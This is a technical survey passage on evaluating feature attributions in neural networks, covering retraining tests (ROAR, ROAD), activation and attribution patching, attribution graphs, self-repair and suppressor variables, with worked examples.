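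This is another case of overdetermination, this time in the data, because either thermometer is sufficient for the task. Leaving out both would show that the task requires at least one of them. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that the method extends easily to several features at once, but someone has to guess which ones belong together. The paper also warns that a model refitted without one feature may select quite different features from the original.

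### What a rise in error can prove

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between the kind of relevance a method targets, which is the kind it is designed to measure, and the kind it identifies. A method identifies a kind of relevance only if it gives a feature a score of zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in that sense.

Leave-one-covariate-out targets a feature's value for prediction. Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected error that any model in a chosen class can achieve with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest it can achieve without feature $j$. With unlimited data and perfect training, the method measures

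$$R^*_{-j} - R^*$$

which is zero exactly when the best model in the class can do without the feature. It therefore identifies what it targets. Integrated Gradients targets functional dependence but doesn't fully identify it, since it can also give zero to a feature that the function uses. The two methods answer different questions, so a non-zero attribution and an importance of zero can both be correct.

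Whether retraining shows a feature to be necessary also depends on the model class. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the target equals $x_2$. A linear model with both features predicts the target perfectly. Without $x_2$, it can do no better than predict the average of 1/3 every time, for a mean squared error of $1/5 - 1/9 = 4/45$. A network that can learn to square $x_1$ can still predict the target perfectly without $x_2$.

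A rise in error can still tell us something about the original network. Suppose its expected error is lower than $R^*_{-j}$. If it ignored feature $j$, we could fix that input at a constant and get a network that works without the feature, yet has a lower error than the best such network, which is impossible. The original network must therefore depend on feature $j$. (This assumes that the class of models without the feature includes the network with that input fixed.)

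In practice we know only the error of one retrained network, which may not be the best one possible. A rise in error is therefore good evidence of functional dependence, though not proof, while the lack of a rise is hardly any evidence against it, as $f_{\text{single}}$ shows.

Raskutti and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated data in which the outcome depended on both members of three pairs of nearly identical features, while 12 other features were irrelevant. With 500 cases, leave-one-covariate-out gave all the paired features small scores, similar in size to those the irrelevant features received through random error. Integrated Gradients, which they applied to the true function, gave high scores to both members of each pair. In other simulations, where features mattered only in combination, leave-one-covariate-out missed them because the refitted models had not learned the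 interactions.

### Remove and retrain

An image has too many pixels for anyone to retrain a network without each of them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, instead used retraining to compare whole attribution methods. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
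2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, for example the top 10% or the top 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A method does better on the test the further the accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods on three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). They created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

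Their results were strong evidence against testing without retraining. On ImageNet, the original network correctly classified 76.68% of the unaltered images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from missing information.

A small experiment confirmed this. Only four of 16 features were informative, and the researchers deliberately removed the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as it would have with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they started removing the informative features.

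Removing the pixels that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest did less damage than removing random pixels. Only two kinds of method, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat random removal. Both use the scores from several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

A non-zero Integrated Gradients score can still be meaningful despite these results. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains after a large group of pixels is removed, while the dummy axiom concerns whether the original network depends on a single pixel. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features than a measure of one particular model.

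Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attributions explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't drop, the original network may not have used those pixels, or other pixels may carry the same information. When features are redundant, they expect accuracy to fall sharply once all of them are removed. But ROAR cannot show which ranking is correct for $f_{\text{single}}$, because removing either thermometer and retraining leaves the accuracy unchanged.

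### Information in the shape of the gaps

The pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a gap on the same side. The retrained network can predict the label from the gap's position, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR scores the method poorly even though it correctly marked the object.

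They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

ROAR should measure only $I(C; x' \mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixel values. If the replacement colour is easy to recognise, the pattern $M$ of replaced pixels can be recovered from the image, so $I(C; M \mid x')$ is zero. ROAR's result then also includes all of $I(C; M)$, the information in the pattern itself.

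To see how large this effect can be, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the patterns alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to find by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first. When they filled the gaps with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so which methods looked good depended on the order of removal. With ROAD's replacements, the correlation rose to 0.61.

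The rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues concluded that they could skip retraining, which cut the computing time to about 1% of what it was with retraining. Skipping it avoids the problem of explaining one network by training another, but again requires a good replacement value. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

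ROAD doesn't correct another bias, which favours attributions that form solid patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

Removing a solid block of pixels lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. When Song and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random from photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy. When they removed a random rectangle of the same area, accuracy fell to 5%. Neither choice of pixels depended on a network. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed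 that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues also prove that a method can do better on ROAR by giving less information about the network. In a simplified version of their example, two fair coins are flipped and the label is the result of the first. Suppose a badly trained network uses only the second coin. An accurate attribution method identifies the second coin, ROAR removes it, and a new network predicts the label perfectly from the first. A method that selects the first coin for every network gets the best possible ROAR result.

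### Negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of ROAR's result for Integrated Gradients to how ROAR treats negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes those with large negative scores last, even though they can be very informative.

Suppose a network distinguishes cars from trucks, and large wheels count in favour of "truck" and against "car". ROAR removes the wheels from pictures of trucks, where they get positive scores, but leaves them in pictures of cars, where they get negative scores. A network retrained on the altered pictures can then learn that any picture with wheels shows a car. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such shared features become more informative about the label after the removal than before.

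Even a feature that supports the correct label can get a negative score. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each label and then convert these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a feature raises the raw score of "car" from 0 to 1 and that of "truck" from 0 to 3. The probability of "car" falls from 0.5 to

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^3} \approx 0.12$$

The feature supports "car", but it supports "truck" more, so its attribution for the probability of "car" is negative.

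To test the explanation, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels in two ways, either starting with the highest Integrated Gradients scores or starting with the lowest. They then retrained the networks and measured their accuracy:

| Dataset | Random 10% kept | Lowest-scoring 10% kept | Highest-scoring 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
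| STL10 (photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

ROAR uses the middle column, where high accuracy counts against the attribution method. But the highest-scoring pixels were even more useful than the lowest-scoring ones, so informative pixels were at both ends of Integrated Gradients' ranking. Hooker and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. When they squared the scores, which removes the sign, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

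One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Another is to keep the highest-scoring pixels and measure how well a network can perform with them. Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only the last layer of the original network, to keep most of it unchanged. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets in this test, with an accuracy of 96.5% on the digits, compared with 32.9% for random pixels.

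Cai and colleagues count it in favour of their tests that Integrated Gradients scores best, as its theory predicts. This is partly circular, because the tests are supposed to check whether the theory is right. The shape of the kept region could also reveal the label, as it does in ROAR. But the tests can also give results that the theory doesn't predict. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did no better than random.

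*F-Fidelity* (2024) checks its own test in a less circular way. It adds increasing amounts of random error to one attribution method's scores, so the correct ranking of the resulting versions is known in advance. On images, time series and text, the test recovered this ranking more reliably than earlier tests did.

Differences between training runs add uncertainty to any test that involves retraining. Hooker and colleagues found little variation in accuracy across their five runs, but the variation can be larger. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on STL10, the average accuracy was 42.6% for Integrated Gradients and 37.0% for SmoothGrad, with standard deviations of 5.1 and 2.3 points, so a single run of each could have reversed their order. The effect of removing one pixel and retraining would usually be far too small to distinguish from such variation. Even two runs with the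 same accuracy may produce networks that use different features, as $f_{\text{average}}$ and $f_{\text{single}}$ do.

### Training one network on incomplete inputs

A compromise is to train a single network on inputs with randomly missing features. The network then learns to handle missing features, so we can compare its outputs with and without a given feature and don't need to train another network.

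A flexible network can learn to predict the temperature from the two thermometers, with a special marker for a missing reading. If the average temperature is 0 and both thermometers read 2, a well-trained network outputs 2 with both readings, 2 with either one alone and 0 with neither. These outputs show what the network actually does when a reading is missing. Occlusion now gives each thermometer a score of 0, because the output stays at 2 when only one reading is removed. The Shapley value gives each a score of 1, the average of the 2 it adds to the output when it comes first and the 0 it adds when it comes second.

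But this is a different network from the original. Training with missing readings leads to the same outputs whether the developer would otherwise have got $f_{\text{average}}$ or $f_{\text{single}}$. The scores are correct for the new network, but they can't show that $f_{\text{single}}$ ignored $x_1$.

*The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* works out the change exactly for linear models. Suppose training replaces each feature with its average with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. With enough data, this is equivalent to fitting the original data by least squares with the added penalty

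$$-\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(\beta_i x_i, \beta_j x_j)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$. The penalty discourages contributions that cancel each other and rewards contributions that rise and fall together. For nearly identical features, it favours equal contributions.

For the two thermometers, still with an average of 0, minimising the error plus the penalty gives both readings the coefficient

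$$\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \frac{1}{2 - \lambda}$$

If half of the readings are missing during training, both coefficients are 2/3. When both thermometers work and read 2, the model outputs 8/3, which is a third too high. Training with missing readings has made the model more accurate on incomplete inputs but less accurate on complete ones. With 10% missing, the output is only about 5% too high. A linear model has this trade-off because its coefficients stay the same when a reading is missing. A flexible network can avoid it if its input includes a marker for missing readings.

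The paper also reports experiments on networks with up to ten hidden layers, trained on data about credit risk, income and customer churn. The experiments used Integrated Gradients to measure the features' contributions. As the share of missing features rose, the penalty fell, as in the linear case, and the networks' performance tended to get worse.

Language models may be able to avoid this drawback. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with some of the words masked. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer off-distribution for the model. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in masked words, which probably helped.

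For a network trained this way, a non-zero occlusion score comes much closer to the but-for test than it does for an ordinary network. The score means that the network would have given a different output if the word had been missing, and the network has learned how to respond to missing words. But the developer has to deploy that same network. If it is only a stand-in for an ordinary network, its scores can be non-zero for features that the ordinary network doesn't use, as conditional Shapley values can.

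## Does the inference hold for features inside a network, which can be switched off?

A researcher can switch off an internal feature while a network runs, so comparing the output with and without it doesn't require retraining. If the output changes, the output depended on that feature. But attribution methods often only estimate the change. Even an exact measurement may not show what the feature does in a normal run, because later layers respond to its removal.

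### Ablation and activation patching

Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A typical language model is a transformer, which keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to the lists. Its attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and its MLP block, a small network, processes each list separately. After the last layer, the last token's list determines a score for every possible next token.

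**Ablation** sets the output of an attention head, a layer or a single internal feature to zero, its average or another fixed value, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. **Activation patching** instead inserts the value the component had on a different input. For example, a model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher can run the model on the same sentence with other names, copy one head's output from that run into the original run, and see whether the score for "Mary" falls.

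Let $a$ be the component's actual value, $a'$ its replacement and $M(a)$ the score of interest. The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

This is occlusion applied inside the network, with the sign flipped. A non-zero effect therefore shows that this particular output would have been different if the component had taken the value $a'$, which a non-zero Integrated Gradients score or Shapley value does not show.

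The researcher still has to choose a replacement value. Suppose a component outputs 10 for every text. Setting it to zero could ruin the model's predictions, because later layers depend on the 10. Setting it to its average or patching in its value from another text would change nothing, because the 10 carries no information about the text. Ablation can also create a state unlike those the later layers received in training. Patching gives the component a realistic value, but that value may not fit the rest of the state.

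### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, which computes the slope of the score with respect to every component at once. It multiplies each slope by the size of the change:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

Attribution patching would be exact if the score changed linearly between $a$ and $a'$. It can fail badly if a unit is saturated, meaning that a further increase no longer affects the output. If the score is the earlier function $1 - \max(0, 1 - a)$, attribution patching estimates no effect for a patch from 2 to 0, although the score falls by 1. For a patch from 0 to 2, the slope at the start is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the real effect.

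A non-zero estimate still proves that the score depends on the component, for the same reason as with gradient times input, but it doesn't prove that the patch changes the score. If $M(a) = a(2 - a)$, for example, patching $a$ from 0 to 2 leaves the score at 0, but the estimate is 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in how the rest of the network responds to the patch. For a component with a single value, the largest part of the error is usually

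$$\tfrac{1}{2} M''(a) \, (a' - a)^2$$

They add this term to the estimate, and for large changes they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The steps matter for the saturated unit because its slope is constant near 2, which makes the correction there zero. Five equal steps from 2 to 0 give an estimate of −0.8, close to the true −1.

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, an attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

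With five steps, the error in GPT-2 on the task with the two names fell from 18% to 3%. But on a test of factual knowledge in another small model, it fell only from 69% to 64%, and adding up slopes at ten points along the path did no better. With enough points, this sum must equal the exact effect, just as Integrated Gradients scores must add up to the change in output. So either the score changes very abruptly along the path or something else contributes to the error.

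Other comparisons also show that the quality of the estimates varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored the connections between components and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. The paper concludes that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, because the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, but this doesn't follow. If the paper used an ordinary regression, 27% corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and a slope of 0.53 then means that the estimates were about as spread out as the true effects, so they were not too large on the whole, though they were often wrong.

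*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) between the effects predicted by attribution patching and the true effects in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls robots. Attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a kind of input change whose true effect was negative. Such errors may be easier to fix where they are concentrated in a few places. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error, and that a component's error on some prompts predicted its error on others well.

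### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and layers often do many unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what removing one of them removes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, instead use internal features that a second network has learned. They build an attribution graph, a diagram of how these features lead to one output, as follows:

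1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the language model's MLP blocks. It has millions of features but uses only a small number of them for any one word. Many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital" or a number that ends in 6.
2. For the prompt they want to explain, they replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder. They add correction terms for whatever it gets wrong and hold the attention patterns (which words each head reads from) at their original values. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
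3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If the earlier feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to the later feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the contribution is $A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$.
4. They remove the features and connections with little influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the features.

Within the replacement model, each contribution is exact. If a feature has an activation of 3 and connects to a later feature with a weight of 2, removing the earlier feature lowers the later feature's total input by 6, provided no other feature changes. So if a contribution is non-zero, the later feature's input depends on the earlier feature.

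But this proof applies to the replacement model, not to the language model. The correction terms make the two agree on the prompt, but they could still respond differently to a change. Without those terms, a replacement model built with the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original in only about half of the tests. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and check them by changing features in the original model.

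In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, calculated 36 + 59. The graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing the last digit but not the tens digit. This is much better evidence for the graph than an arbitrary wrong answer would be. But the effect doesn't show exactly what a feature represents. The researchers at first thought one feature meant that the sum ended in 5, when it in fact responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

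Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted, summed over all the paths between two features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good agreement, but some of it comes from the test's design. Because the attention patterns were held fixed, direct effects between features were, as they acknowledge, "nearly forced to be confirmed", so only the effects that pass through other features really test the graph.

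A tougher test was to make the same changes in both the replacement model and the original and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects on the two models' internal states pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

Zero represents absence more naturally for learned features than for pixels, because most features have an activation of exactly zero on most texts. However, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation to change the output noticeably. In the addition example, they reversed the activation's sign. These features never have negative activations in a normal run, so such an experiment doesn't show what the output would have been without the feature.

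The graphs also leave out what determines which words the model attends to. For a multiple-choice question, the graph could show that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted attribution graphs to an image generator, where each graph explains one internal feature at one step of generation rather than a whole image.

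### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can have a small effect even if the component contributed a lot, because later layers may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the answer's score, with all other layers held at their original outputs. The total effect is the change in the score when the layer's output is replaced and later layers can respond.

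The two measures disagreed for most layers, and the total effect was usually smaller. When the researchers replaced the output of a middle layer's attention heads, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. If a layer directly contributed 10 points to the score, replacing its output would therefore lower the score by only about 3. Some later attention layers added more to the score than before, and some MLP blocks that normally lower the score lowered it by less.

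McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model. A component normally outputs $x = u$, and the final output is

$$y = x + f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting $x$ to zero switches on the backup $f$, so $y$ stays at $u$. The total effect is zero, although $x$ produced the whole output in the normal run.

This is a case of preemption, which the Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause handles well. If we hold $f$ at its actual value of 0 and remove $x$, the output falls to 0, so $x$ is a cause. The direct effect makes the same comparison. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the original layer or the ones that compensate, and suggest that theories of actual causation might help. In the simple model, $x$ is clearly responsible, because the backup contributed nothing until someone removed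 $x$.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation when individual attention heads were removed from models of various families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing a head that supported an answer could raise that answer's score.

Part of the compensation comes from a step near the end of the network that rescales the final vector to a standard length. Suppose this vector has a component of 3 in favour of the answer and an unrelated component of 4, so its length is 5 and the answer's score is 3/5, or 0.6. If we removed a head that contributed 1 of the 3 and still divided by 5, the score would fall to 0.4. But the vector is now shorter, with a length of about 4.47, so dividing by its new length gives a score of about 0.45, which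 restores almost a quarter of the loss.

Compensation makes a zero effect hard to interpret, and it can change the size and sign of a non-zero one. But a non-zero total effect still shows that the output would have differed with the replacement value.

Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that changing one component at a time can also miss the causes of an overdetermined output, for example when two heads both supply the answer. Both heads are active in the normal run, unlike a backup head.

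Mueller also pointed out that if $y$ depends on a feature $f$, and $f$ depends on $x$, $y$ need not depend on $x$. This can affect attribution graphs. For example, if $f = x$ and $y = x - f$, then $y$ is always zero. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence by taking the absolute value of each contribution and scaling the contributions to each feature so that they add up to 1. Half of $y$'s input then comes from $x$ directly and half comes from $x$ through $f$, so $x$ gets the highest possible influence, 1, even though ablating it has no effect. In the three examples they plotted, they found relatively few features with a large influence and no effect, so this may not be a common problem.

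### Effects through an idle pathway

An intervention can also make a network produce its output in an unusual way. Researchers often patch a direction, which is a particular combination of several units' values, instead of a whole component. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that such a patch can affect the output through a pathway that is normally idle.

For example, suppose a network has three internal units with the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit does not affect the output, and the second is always zero, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third unit.

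We now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run on $x = 3$, but only along the direction that raises the first two units equally. Their average is 0.5 in the original run and 1.5 in the $x = 3$ run, so the patch adds 1 to each and the units become $(2, 1, 1)$. The output is now 3, the same as for $x = 3$. This effect comes from the second unit, which is never active in a normal run, so it doesn't show that the direction stores the input. If we replace both units completely with their values from the $x = 3$ run, they become $(3, 0)$ and the output stays at 1.

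Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice resulted from how that team trained and evaluated the directions. The reply is a good reason not to reject every patched direction that partly involves inactive units. But the direction in the example is still not a good explanation of the network's normal behaviour, as patching the whole units easily shows.

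*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found a related difference between patching a whole state and patching a learned direction in a language model. Holding the attention weights fixed preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole state. Patching a learned direction also had effects outside the intended route, largely through the attention weights. A very small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only if its attention score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A learned direction can cause such a change where an ordinary whole-state patch doesn't.

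The intervention changed the output in all of these cases, so the effect is real. It shows what the network can do with the patched value, but not whether the network normally uses the same pathway.

### Comparison with random features

A non-zero effect is also weak evidence that researchers have found the right features if changing almost any features would have had a similar effect. Researchers can test this by changing randomly chosen features as a control. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) describes a program that groups the features of an attribution graph by the concepts they seem to represent, and a 2026 revision added such a control.

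The researchers tried to replace one answer with another in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is" with "Indianapolis". They suppressed the features for Indiana and Indianapolis and amplified those for Minnesota and Saint Paul. They then repeated the experiment with random features from outside the labelled groups, using the same number of features in each layer.

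| Subject | Old answer gone: selected features | Old answer gone: random features | New answer appears: selected features | New answer appears: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Random features suppressed the old answer nearly as often as the selected ones for US states, and more often for the other three subjects. Without this control, the selected features' 92.8% success rate would have looked like strong evidence that they produced the answer. The random features also had real effects, so the output did depend on their values. But because they too could suppress the old answer, its loss is weak evidence of which features normally produce it.

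The new answer is much better evidence, because random features hardly ever produced it. (The 4.6% is probably too high, since the paper elsewhere reports 0.2% for the best of three random sets under the same settings.) Many disturbances can make a network lose an answer, but few will make it produce one particular alternative.

The control doesn't show that ablation alone would suppress answers so easily. The experiments multiplied the suppressed features by −2 and the amplified ones by 20, and such strong amplification might replace the old answer by itself. The random features also matched the selected ones in number and layer, but not in their influence on the output.

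Another control therefore used the features with the highest influence in the attribution graph, up to the same total influence as the selected features. For US states, the high-influence features produced the new answer in 4.2% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the selected features. The comparison favored the selected features, because they got the best result from several subsets and the high-influence features had only one set. Still, it suggests that a high influence score is a poor guide to which features carry a particular answer.

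A fairer comparison used 22 features that people had chosen and labelled in a public graph for a prompt about Dallas, whose state capital is Austin. The researchers used the labels to decide which features to amplify, and tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about 49 other states. They tried the same range of subsets and strengths with the correct labels and with the labels shuffled among the same features, and succeeded for 38 states with the correct labels and none with the shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the labels identified what the features do, at least for the Dallas prompt, the only one in the study with a public graph that people had labelled.

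## If the network uses a feature, does the feature bear on what is being predicted?

A network may rely on a feature that carries no information about the target by itself, because the feature helps cancel noise in another feature. Attribution methods give such a feature, called a suppressor, a non-zero score. The score correctly reflects the network's use of the feature, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the feature by itself is related to the target, such as a disease or a loan default.

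### Suppressors

Suppose a model has to recover a signal $s$ from two sensors. The first picks up the signal and some noise, so $x_1 = s + n$. The second picks up only the noise, so $x_2 = n$. If signal and noise are independent, the best model subtracts one reading from the other:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

When $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the sensors read 3 and 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives them scores of 3 and −2, and the other three formulas give the same scores because the model is linear. The second score is right about the model, since the output would have been 3 instead of 1 if the second sensor had read 0. But tampering with that sensor would not change the signal, and $x_2$ is independent of the signal, so the second reading is informative only once we know the first.

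The point goes back to brain imaging, where researchers often train a linear model on recordings and read its weights as a map of the brain. In 2014 Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discussed which methods allow such readings. A channel that records only noise can get a large weight, which matters to a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates before removing tissue. Their alternative to the weights is the covariance between each feature and the model's output:

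$$a_j = \text{Cov}(x_j, F(x))$$

In the example, this gives the variance of $s$ for the first sensor and zero for the second. But it has the opposite weakness for anyone studying the model, because a third sensor that records the signal would get a non-zero value even if the model ignored that sensor.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case, in which the noise in the two features has a correlation of $c$ and standard deviations of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The weights of the best classifier satisfy

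$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

so the best classifier ignores the suppressor only if the noise is uncorrelated. They also show that deletion tests reward methods for crediting suppressors. Setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the average squared error by $w_1^2 c^2 \sigma_1^2$, and shuffling its values among the cases raises the error by twice as much.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which SHAP and several other methods also attributed importance to suppressors. According to the paper, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

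### An error, or the answer to a different question?

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that definition, the second sensor's score of −2 is a false positive. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) bases its argument on what people want explanations for. An expert who doesn't expect a suppressor to matter may wrongly distrust a good model that uses one. Someone who wants to change an outcome may change a feature that affects only the prediction, as when treating a symptom leaves the underlying condition unchanged.

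The opposing view is that the score is correct, but the reader is using it to answer a different question. Raskutti and colleagues treat the different kinds of relevance as answers to different scientific questions, which need not agree. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attribution methods fail because people use them to answer questions they were not designed for.

The second view is right about the score. If the second sensor failed and read 0, the output would triple, which an engineer who had seen a score of zero for that sensor would not expect. Even the critics need to know when a network uses a suppressor. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) advises against "correcting" a network that uses a watermark only to cancel its effect on the rest of the picture, since this could make the network worse. It adds that a model of reoffending may include race or sex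 solely to remove their influence from its predictions, which may be legally and ethically desirable. An auditor who took a non-zero score for race as proof of discrimination would mistake the removal of race's influence for discrimination.

But the critics are right that many users want to learn about the world, and that these users can't tell from scores alone whether a feature is a suppressor. One remedy is to test separately whether the feature is associated with the target. If the network uses a feature that fails this test, the feature is probably a suppressor. The test can also mislead, because both fair coins in the earlier example would fail it, even though each is informative when combined with the other.

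### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Users often assume that a high score marks something the network has learned to treat as evidence, and a well-known case from 2019 seemed to confirm this. The case involved layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. Applied to a network that distinguished horses from cars, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in the images. The watermark was more common in one class, so LRP seemed to have revealed that the network was using it as a shortcut.

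Clark and colleagues tested whether a watermark has to be informative for this to happen. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three datasets:

- In the confounded dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- In the balanced dataset, half of each had one, so the watermark gave no information about the animal.
- In the third dataset, no picture had one.

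They trained 25 networks on each dataset and tested how often a network gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. The confounded networks did so 92% of the time on confounded pictures but only 79% of the time on balanced ones, so they had learned to use the watermark. The balanced networks did so 89% of the time on both.

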